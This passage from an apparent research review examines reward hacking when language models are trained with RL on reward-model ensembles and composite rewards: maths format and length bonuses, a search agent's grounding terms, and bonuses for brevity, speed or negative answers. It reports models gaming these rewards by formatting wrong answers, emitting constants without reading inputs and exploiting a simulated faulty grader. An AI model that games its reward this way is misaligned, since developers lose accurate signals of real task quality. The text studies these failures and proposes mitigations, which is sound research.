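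Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single model. The gain was up to about 75 percent when they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not.

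Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score substantially. Coste and colleagues also found that five models were hardly better than four.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times per task. The resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

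Ensembles were more effective when their reward models differed in pretraining, not just fine-tuning. The researchers used best-of-64 sampling to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger T5 model to compare the results with the starting model's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3 percent of comparisons. This rose to 87.3 percent when the researchers averaged five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90.0 percent when the five differed in pretraining. However, pretraining a language model five times is expensive.

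Even the more diverse ensembles did not always prevent overoptimization. When training used a single reward model of the smallest size, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score given by the larger reward model from −0.46 to −1.78. When training used the average of five pretrained versions of that size, the same change still lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded. About 8 percent of the answers in their helpfulness data contained lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After a model was trained on the ensemble's rewards, about half of its answers contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers,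 which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

A standard formula shows why adding models doesn't solve this. If each of k models has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40 percent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the proxy reward carry over to the gold reward when the two are close on the starting model's answers, and derives how quickly averaging brings them closer. But training moves the model away from those answers, toward text on which the errors may be more alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges. If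 every judge overrates lists by one point, the variance between their scores doesn't change.

Models from different developers can also fail together. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged four language models' confidence that a solution was correct. The four came from different families and included the model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. These problems have known answers, so measuring the decline didn't require a gold model.

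Ensembles therefore can't replace thresholds in a composite reward. Five accurate word counts of the same answer would be identical, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that the answer is far too long. A developer could use an ensemble to make each learned component more reliable and then hold that component at a threshold, but none of these studies tested the combination.

### How well a gold model stands in for people

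When a gold model judges a method, failure is stronger evidence than success, because a method can succeed if the gold model shares the proxy's mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' main experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the gold model was correct by definition. Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more than a model's. A method that overoptimizes under these favorable conditions will probably struggle with human labels too.

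Some gold models, including StarlingRM-34B, also learned from AI feedback rather than directly from human judgment. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on UltraFeedback, which Kim and Seo describe as feedback generated by GPT-4. Dai and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, a related model, is therefore not very independent.

Coste and colleagues' gold model learned from human preferences. Wolf and colleagues later used the same model, arguing that it could substitute for human labellers because it was much larger than their proxies. Greater size may help a model learn subtler preferences, but it doesn't remove biases that come from shared data.

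Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of such a bias. Their larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on this data, they found more overoptimization than the T5 judge had shown, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew.

Kim and Seo's results suggest that a gold score can be a poor target. When they trained a model directly on StarlingRM-34B with the AlpacaFarm prompts, its win rate rose to 44.0, higher than with any of the hand-built rewards, but its score on the other language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. Some of this drop may come from longer answers, which share a smaller proportion of their words with short references, but the gold score clearly left out something the tasks measured.

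Newer work has the same problem. Raychev and colleagues found that judges trained to answer immediately produced better writers than judges that reasoned first, but their gold model also answered immediately and came from the same Qwen3 family. They acknowledge that some of the advantage could reflect shared preferences. They propose comparing the gold model with its version before fine-tuning, on both human stories and the trained writers' output, but warn that agreement between the two wouldn't establish how good people would find the writing.

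A proxy point found with a gold model is therefore an estimate for that gold model. A developer could check it by asking people to rate three saved models, from before, at and after the predicted peak. At 300 ratings per model, as in the earlier dialogue study, this would take 900 ratings, far fewer than mapping the whole curve would require. The check could reveal a large error in the proxy point, but probably not a small one.

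## Weighted sums that rose while accuracy fell in mathematics and agent training

In two cases from 2026, one in mathematics and one in training a search agent, accuracy fell while the total reward rose. Both rewards were weighted sums that included correctness as a component.

### Equal weights on accuracy, format and length

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train language models on 10,000 maths problems. Each response got three scores:

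- **Accuracy** is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
- **Format** is 1 if the response consists of a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer block, and 0 otherwise.
- **Length** is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,000 tokens, the maximum length.

The training reward was the unweighted sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses also became much shorter.

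In the dialogue experiment, METEOR and intent each had a level beyond which the evaluation score fell. Format and length are different, because a response that gets full marks on all three scores is the best kind of response. Yuan and colleagues argue that summing the scores caused the failure, even though each component was reasonable to reward.

### Why different responses look the same after summing

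The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the scores. With scores written as (accuracy, format, length), the profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all add up to 1, so training treats a correct response the same as a wrong one with the right format. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing. Ties at a total of 2 probably matter more in practice.

| Response | Profile | Reward |
|---|---|---|
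| Correct, formatted, within the length limit | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Correct, unformatted, within the length limit | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Wrong, formatted, within the length limit | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Correct, unformatted, too long | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 55.9 percent of the test problems but used the required format in only 25.6 percent of its responses. So at least 30 percent of its responses were correct but not in the required format. These received no more reward than wrong responses in the required format, which are much easier to learn to produce.

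GRPO compares responses to the same problem, in groups of eight here. Suppose seven are wrong but formatted and short, so each scores 2. The effect on the eighth, correct response depends on its format and length:

- If it is formatted and short, it scores 3 and gets a large positive advantage of about 2.6.
- If it is unformatted and short, it also scores 2, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.
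- If it is unformatted and 2,950 tokens long, it scores 1.25, so training makes it less likely.

Correct responses can then become too rare to learn from. If every problem were equally hard, an accuracy of 0.258 would leave about 9 percent of eight-response groups with no correct response, and an accuracy of 0.090 would leave 47 percent. Since real problems vary in difficulty, the true shares are probably higher. In these groups, only format and length can affect the update, and if all eight responses satisfy both, there is no update. Yuan and colleagues call this stage shortcut lock-in.

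*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar collapse under GRPO with a length penalty, in which response length and accuracy both drop suddenly. It links the collapse to groups of responses whose rewards are nearly equal. In Yuan and colleagues' reward, a 300-token response gets no more credit for length than a 2,000-token one. Very short responses may have spread because they reliably finish both blocks before the limit.

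The problem also extends beyond mathematics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) warns that under a simple weighted sum, a model may raise easy scores such as length in ways that reduce factual consistency.

### Weights that respond to each component

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each component i, it tracks a running average μᵢ, a running standard deviation σᵢ, and the latest change in the running average, Δᵢ. With K components and μ̄ as the mean of their running averages, it calculates:

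shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ))

volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε)

progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−k_pΔᵢ)

weight: wᵢ = K SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is always positive and grows with x. A component therefore gets more weight if it is below the components' average, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving. The weights add up to K. In the maths runs, k_s and k_p were 5, λ was 1 and ε was 0.001.

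Suppose accuracy averages 0.10, format and length each average 0.95, and none of them is changing. If all three are treated as pass-or-fail scores, the shortfall terms are about 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others, and the volatility terms are about 3.97 for accuracy and 1.23 for each of the others. The weights are then about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 each for format and length. A short response that is correct but unformatted now scores 2.93, while a short response that is wrong but formatted scores 0.13.

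The progress term has much less influence. Each new batch makes up a tenth of the running average, so if accuracy in one batch is 0.20 below that average, Δ is only −0.02. This raises the progress term by about 7 percent.

Unlike the Lagrangian methods, AMRP has no thresholds, and like a floor, it can't push a component back down. It also gives more weight to the lowest-scoring component, even if developers care more about another. If accuracy were at 0.9 and a strict brevity score at 0.3, AMRP would shift weight toward brevity. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

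### Results on two models

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal fixed weights and with two versions of DRBO, an earlier reweighting method. One version gives more weight to low-scoring components and the other to components that are improving. The table shows averages, in percent, over three sets of competition-style maths problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME).

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Format | Length | DeepSeek-Math-7B accuracy | Format | Length |
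|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| DRBO, favoring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 16.0 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| DRBO, favoring improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 16.4 | 65.3 | 45.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

For Qwen3-4B, training with fixed weights lowered accuracy by 18 points. AMRP avoided this loss but scored much lower on format and length. Its average across the three scores was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for the fixed-weight run. Developers who valued the components equally would prefer the fixed-weight model. AMRP's model is better here because accuracy measures true quality better than the sum does.

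Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need more reasoning, so more responses reach the 3,000-token limit before closing the required blocks. This lowers the format and length scores together. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from the token limit.

With DeepSeek-Math-7B, by contrast, fixed weights nearly doubled average accuracy, even though format and length scores reached almost 98 percent. This is probably because the base model rarely solved the problems before training, so it had much more accuracy to gain from practice than to lose. Accuracy rose from 21 to 36 percent on MATH-500 but fell from 0.6 percent to zero on AIME, the hardest set.

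Further runs with Qwen3-4B suggest that summing the scores only partly explains the large loss of accuracy under GRPO. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 54.3 percent under PPO and 52.5 percent under GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each component before adding them. Both are close to the starting 55.9 percent. The training algorithm also matters because it determines how the scores affect the model.

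Exact ties do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also tried GRPO with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. With these weights, a short response scores 2.25 if it is correct but unformatted and 1.5 if it is wrong but formatted. Accuracy still fell to 45.9 percent. A developer can give correctness more weight than format and still lose accuracy if format is much easier to learn.

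Fixed equal weights clearly lowered accuracy on MATH-500, to 72.0 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for AMRP. AMRP's gain over the untrained model is less certain. It was only 0.2 points on MATH-500, so nearly all of it came from AMC and AIME, which have 83 and 30 distinct problems. The researchers ran each problem 32 times, but at a sampling temperature of zero, which normally produces nearly identical responses, so the repeats add little information.

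The main tables also report single training runs. AMRP beat equal fixed weights in all 12 settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, but its average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 percent. The reported setting was the best of the 12, and two settings ended below the untrained model. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56.3 and 57.1 percent, still within that range. These runs support changing the weights but are weak evidence about which signals matter.

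### Citations and open-ended answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, with one score for correctness and one for citation quality. In one example, the passages named the person the question asked for, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave the name.

Fixed weights raised Qwen3-4B's average correctness over two question sets from 37.1 to 38.4 and its average citation score from 48.4 to 63.7. AMRP reached 43.7 and 74.6. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, fixed weights raised the citation score but lowered correctness for both models, from 22.2 to 18.0 for Qwen3-4B and from 21.7 to 14.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

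AMRP raised Llama's correctness on ELI5 to 65.3, but Qwen3-4B's only to 23.5. Llama's large gain needs a separate check because the same kind of automatic evaluator produced both the training reward and the final score. Llama may have learned to satisfy the evaluator without giving better answers.

In the third experiment, one learned reward model scored all three components: helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They mostly improved together, so there was little imbalance to fix. AMRP raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama. The reward model used for training also scored the results, so this experiment can't reveal overoptimization.

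### A search agent rewarded for good habits

Verma (2026) reports the second case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and searching again if necessary. When Verma rewarded only correct answers, accuracy levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent. Verma then added four reward components to encourage better search behavior.

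| Component | What it measures | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Word overlap between the answer and the reference | Adds |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between queries | Subtracts |
| Action penalty | Malformed search commands | Subtracts |

The reward was a weighted sum:

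reward = F1 + w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × action penalty

The agent could therefore raise its reward by improving its search habits even if its answers got worse. Suppose the reward is the F1 score plus 0.3 times the grounding score, minus 0.05 per search. An agent that makes four searches and scores 0.4 on F1 and 0.6 on grounding receives 0.4 + 0.18 − 0.20 = 0.38. If it makes one search and copies more from the passage, F1 might fall to 0.3 and grounding rise to 0.9, which would give a reward of 0.3 + 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.52.

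### The decline before step 1302

Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, averaged about 26.8 percent on held-out questions at step 500. By step 1000 it had fallen to about 19.9 percent, while the training score had risen to about 0.50. Grounding was about 88 percent, and the agent was making about one search per question.

The run collapsed at step 1302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the main cause. Verma blames the linear reward, though the rerun doesn't test that explanation directly.

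Verma's account is inconsistent in two places. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1302, but the figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1000. Verma also describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but the log shows about one search per question. The log is more plausible given the reward, because a single search incurs little penalty and can't repeat an earlier query.

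The size of the decline is also uncertain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per benchmark. If these averages come from such evaluations on six benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 points, so the 6.9-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

### The redesigned reward and its results

Verma's new reward made the four added components depend on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × action penalty)

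Here σ is the sigmoid function. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore receives no reward for grounding, but it also receives no penalties, even after 20 pointless searches. For web agents, Verma recommends keeping penalties for invalid or unsafe actions even when the task fails.

Verma reports that this change stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, a run with the linear reward did not collapse but performed worse than the redesigned version, while a run with F1 alone collapsed into excessive searching by about step 600. Because the linear run did not collapse, Verma concludes that the redesign mainly improved the quality of learning. The tests of individual components are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the cost term, and the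 run without the redundancy term had produced no result.

The final accuracy figures don't show how much the redesign helped. In the main comparison, Verma's agent beat the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 on TriviaQA (61.1 percent against 58.7) and HotpotQA (30.3 against 28.4), but its average over six benchmarks was lower (28.2 against 33.9). Verma credits the new reward for the wins, but the agent's scores on TriviaQA and on another benchmark (33.3 percent) match those of a run that isolated a different change, a better description of the search tool.

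Two larger evaluations of the redesigned agent, each with 500 questions per benchmark, also produced different averages, 30.8 percent and about 23.1 percent. The linear run's 26.8 percent at step 500 lies between them, so it's impossible to tell from these figures whether the redesigned agent surpassed the linear agent's early accuracy. Verma doesn't resolve the discrepancy or base a performance claim on either average.

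Verma also tried four versions that standardized each of the five components separately before combining them, but none beat the redesigned reward. Verma suggests that the components were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled. Separate standardization had helped in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, but they compared it with a plain sum, which is easier to beat.

### What each team monitored

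Yuan and colleagues tracked each component's average, the response length, and the share of responses that were wrong but formatted and short. These measurements were enough to identify the shortcut from training data alone because accuracy was one of the components.

Verma's timeline compares the total training score with held-out accuracy, grounding and the number of searches. F1 was also part of the reward, so plotting it separately might have shown the decline without a held-out test. Verma later recommended logging every component for every response, along with the queries, the retrieved documents and the type of error.

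Verma also looked for an earlier warning and found that, in the four runs with separately standardized components, turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when turns exceed roughly 1.5 times their usual level. That alarm would probably have missed the linear agent's decline, since the agent was making only about one search per question at step 1000. A useful alarm should also respond to unusually low activity.

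### Whether the curves contained a threshold

A developer might cap the easy components at the point where accuracy began to fall. In the maths run, that would suggest a cap of around 0.6, since format and length averaged about 0.59 at step 35 and 0.94 at step 40. However, the two scores rose together, so the developer couldn't tell from this run alone whether format, length or both needed a cap.

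There is also little reason to think a format score above 0.6 is harmful. DeepSeek-Math-7B reached its best accuracy with format at 97 percent, and the DRBO version that favored components that were improving kept Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 51 percent with format at 96 percent. Capping the average format score could even make matters worse, because a model could meet the cap by formatting its wrong answers and leaving its correct ones unformatted.

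The agent's curves are even less informative. Grounding was about 88 percent at step 1000, after accuracy had fallen, but Verma's timeline has no grounding figure for step 500, when accuracy was higher. In the redesigned run, grounding stayed at 100 percent while accuracy on one benchmark rose by 8.4 points between steps 500 and 750. That is only three more correct answers on about 36 questions, but the run gives no sign that high grounding is harmful in itself.

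In both cases, an easy component's score is therefore more useful as a warning than as a target. When the format or grounding score rises quickly while accuracy falls, a developer can pause training and inspect the responses. Requiring accuracy to stay at or above its starting level would address the problem more directly, but neither team tested this.

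## Correctness combined with bonuses for brevity, speed or a negative answer

In the maths and search-agent runs, several easy components rose together, so it was hard to tell how much damage each one did. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) usually combines correctness with a single bonus. It compares gating, which gives credit for the bonus only when the answer is correct, with common ways of adding the two rewards.

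### Bonuses that correct answers can and can't earn

Li and colleagues used two bonuses for maths problems and two for programming problems. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

| Task | Bonus for | Can a correct answer earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | A response under 200 tokens | Yes, if the solution is short |
| Maths | A negative final answer | On about 5 percent of problems |
| Programming | A running time under 60 milliseconds | Yes, if the program is fast |
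| Programming | A running time under 3 milliseconds | No correct program was that fast |

A developer might reasonably want answers that are correct and brief, or programs that are correct and fast. The other two bonuses act as loopholes. The bonus for negative numbers simulates a faulty grader, and the 3-millisecond limit favors programs that exit without solving anything.

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps using GRPO. They sampled eight responses per problem and, in most runs, used no KL penalty. The table gives pass@4 for maths, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

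| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 bonus | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Separately normalized rewards | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
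| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When Qwen3-4B was trained on an equally weighted sum of correctness and the brevity bonus, its responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, enough for an answer template and a guessed number. When the bonus was for negative numbers instead, nearly all of its answers were negative. Compared with training on correctness alone, gating with the brevity bonus shortened responses by 44 percent and lowered pass@4 by about five points.

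The programming results were similar. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 when trained on correctness alone. The equal sum lowered it to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond bonus and 0.108 with the 3-millisecond bonus, while with gating it was 0.595 and 0.585, respectively. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the models trained on the sum output a constant without reading the input.

The brevity results for the small models probably overstate the danger, because Li and colleagues limited their maths responses to 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 497 tokens before training, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. When Li and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training, its accuracy was 5 percent with a 512-token limit and 68 percent with 8,192 tokens. A tight limit makes the correctness reward harder to get at first, which favors an easy bonus. But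 the limit in the programming runs was 4,096 tokens, and the summed reward still did serious damage there.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a model of a single problem and three ways to respond. Giving up earns nothing. A shortcut always earns the bonus, and also earns the correctness reward with probability η. A real attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

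They call a rule for combining two rewards symmetric if swapping the rewards never changes the total. An equally weighted sum and the lower of the two rewards are both symmetric. Their first theorem covers symmetric rules that give more for one reward than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's probability of choosing the shortcut approaches 1, whatever the starting probabilities.

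Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. A real attempt is then correct 91 percent of the time and a shortcut only 10 percent of the time. Yet under a plain sum the shortcut earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 on average, and the attempt earns 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01. In general, the shortcut's lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

where f(1, 0) is the total for one reward and f(0, 0) is the total for none.

The proof compares a shortcut with a real attempt under the same random draws. If both would earn both rewards, they tie. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns one reward, while the attempt earns one only with probability ρ, so the shortcut never does worse. Raising a response's reward can't lower its GRPO advantage if the other responses' rewards in the group stay the same. The shortcut therefore has the highest average advantage at every stage.

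GRPO also makes larger updates to common responses, so a real attempt that starts out common can still gain on the shortcut for a while. But the probability of giving up shrinks to zero, leaving only the attempt and the shortcut. Since advantages average to zero, the shortcut's advantage must then be positive and the attempt's negative, so the shortcut comes to dominate.

The theorem assumes that every update equals its average over all possible groups, with no sampling noise. It also describes the eventual outcome, which may take many updates to reach. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a 5 percent chance of starting with the shortcut, the calculation takes 10,235 updates to reach 99 percent. The theorem also holds ρ fixed, which is a more serious simplification. Real training can make a model better at solving problems, which narrows the shortcut's lead.

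Choosing the shortcut is sometimes correct. If true quality is w_P times correctness plus w_A times the bonus, a real attempt is better only when ρw_P exceeds w_A. With w_P = 0.9 and w_A = 0.1, ρ must be above about 0.11. For a problem that the model almost never solves, a quick wrong answer may be better than a slow one.

### Why a small weight on the bonus can fail

If correctness matters more than brevity, the obvious remedy is to give brevity a small weight. GRPO can cancel that weight. Suppose that a group of eight responses contains no correct answer and four short ones, and that the bonus has weight w. Four responses score w and four score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both w/2. Each short response then has an advantage of

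(w − w/2) / (w/2) = 1

This is true whether w is 1 or 0.001. If only one response is short, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, for any positive weight.

The weight does matter when the group contains a correct response. Suppose one response is correct but long, four are wrong but short, and three are wrong and long. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct response has an advantage of about 2.6 and the short ones about −0.2. The small weight therefore keeps brevity from outweighing correctness on problems that the model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves.

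Most problems were initially too hard for these models. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 7.6 percent of the held-out problems in four attempts, so it could solve at most 15.2 percent in eight. If the training problems were equally hard, at least about 85 percent of its first groups of eight responses contained no correct response. Any short response in those groups got a positive advantage unless all eight were short.

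Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the negative-answer bonus on Qwen3-1.7B. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100 percent negative answers and an accuracy of 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent when correctness was the only reward. With a weight of 0.1, however, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616 and gave negative answers only 4 percent of the time, so a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another. The same cancellation occurs with adaptive weights like those of Yuan and colleagues when only one component varies within a group.

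Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, would give the four short responses an advantage of w/2, so a small weight would produce only a small advantage. In the three-choice model, this variant avoids the shortcut whenever the ratio of bonus weight to correctness weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed on both Qwen3 models, so a small weight remains an option.

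### Normalizing the rewards separately

*GDPO* (2026) proposes the separate normalization that Yuan and colleagues tested, and reports that it prevented a training collapse in mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, MO-GRPO, and training collapsed in both maths settings on both small models.

Separate normalization doesn't help when no response in the group is correct, because only brevity then affects the update. It may not be enough even when one response is correct. In the example with one correct but long response and four wrong but short ones, the correct response gets 2.65 for correctness and −1 for brevity, a total of about 1.65. Each short, wrong response gets −0.38 for correctness and 1 for brevity, a total of 0.62, so training encourages these responses as well as the correct one.

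The first theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which reward a response earned and not just on the total. In the three-choice model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always moves toward the shortcut near the end of training if η is below about 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

### KL penalties and randomly dropped criteria

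Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the equal sum. With a coefficient of 0.01, Qwen3-4B collapsed under both maths bonuses. With a coefficient of 1, its accuracy stayed at about 5 percent, near its starting level. These coefficients differ by a factor of 100, so the results don't rule out a useful value between them.

Another baseline came from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on rubrics, lists of criteria that a language-model judge marks as met or not met. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies a criterion can earn credit at every training step. The method removes a random share of the criteria at each step, usually 30 to 50 percent, but always keeps at least three. Within a step, the judge scores all responses to a problem on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

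Near-duplicate criteria can weaken this method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50 percent.

Yang and colleagues judged the results with a stronger model than the one that supplied the training reward. Removing about half of the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average late-training score from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions. The method reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were removed.

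Li and colleagues had only two criteria, correctness and one bonus, so they couldn't keep three. They always kept correctness and ignored the bonus in a random half of the groups. When a problem has no correct response, half of its groups provide no training signal and the rest still reward the shortcut. This slows the model's shift toward the shortcut but doesn't reverse it.

This version of Rubric Dropout collapsed in three of the four maths runs on the small models. The exception was Qwen3-4B with the bonus for negative answers, which kept an accuracy of 48.8 percent, close to the 50.3 percent it reached when only correctness was rewarded. These runs are a poor test of the original Rubric Dropout, which relies on many criteria so that no single trick always earns credit.

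### How gating works

Li and colleagues call their method trust-anchored gating. One reward is the anchor, and the others count only when a response satisfies it. If correctness c is the anchor and b is the bonus, the reward is

c × (1 + λb) / (1 + λ)

where λ controls the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, as in the main experiments, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct but long answer scores 0.5, and a correct and short answer scores 1. For several bonuses, a sum replaces λb in the numerator, and the sum of their λ values replaces λ in the denominator.

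An earlier method, by Arora and Zanette (2025), applied a length penalty only to correct answers, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes. Verma's redesigned search-agent reward is a smoother version of the same idea. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a bonus for longer answers led a model to write repetitive nonsense up to the length limit, and the proposed remedy is again to give the bonus only for correct answers.

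Li and colleagues add a theorem for the three-choice model. If η is below 1, ρ is above 0 and correctness is the anchor, GRPO's probability of making a real attempt approaches 1 for any positive λ. A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so even a short one can't have a positive advantage.

Withholding reward from answers that earn only the bonus isn't enough. Taking the lower of the correctness and brevity rewards gives nothing for a short, wrong answer, but it also gives nothing for a long, correct one. Qwen3-4B therefore received no reward for solving problems that needed more than 200 tokens, and its pass@4 with the brevity bonus fell to 0.219.

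That rule is the limit of the gating formula as λ grows without bound. Any finite λ still gives long, correct answers some credit, and GRPO's normalization makes even a little credit matter when those are the only correct answers in a group. The rescaling that makes reducing the bonus weight ineffective therefore helps gating. On Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity bonus, accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0 percent for correctness alone.

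### Costs that remain under gating

Models can still learn to give short, wrong answers when the brevity bonus is gated, meaning that only correct answers can earn it. Qwen3-1.7B gave such answers 38.6 percent of the time after gated training, compared with about 7 percent after training on correctness alone. Gated training never rewarded these answers, so the model probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on those it couldn't. Average accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2.8 points for this model and by 6.5 for Qwen3-4B.

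A gated bonus can also discourage correct answers directly. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes training with a reward of 1 for correct answers no longer than the median correct answer in the group, 0.5 for longer correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. In a group with three short correct answers, three long correct ones and two wrong ones, the average reward is 0.5625, so each long correct answer has a negative advantage.

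If half of the correct answers count as short, these values cause the problem once more than two thirds of the group is correct. *Think Twice* attributes a decline in performance to this effect, which discouraged valid derivations of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. To prevent this, the paper raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, while short correct answers still receive a positive advantage and wrong answers a negative one. Li and colleagues' reward has the same three levels when λ = 1, so it could have the same problem on easy questions.

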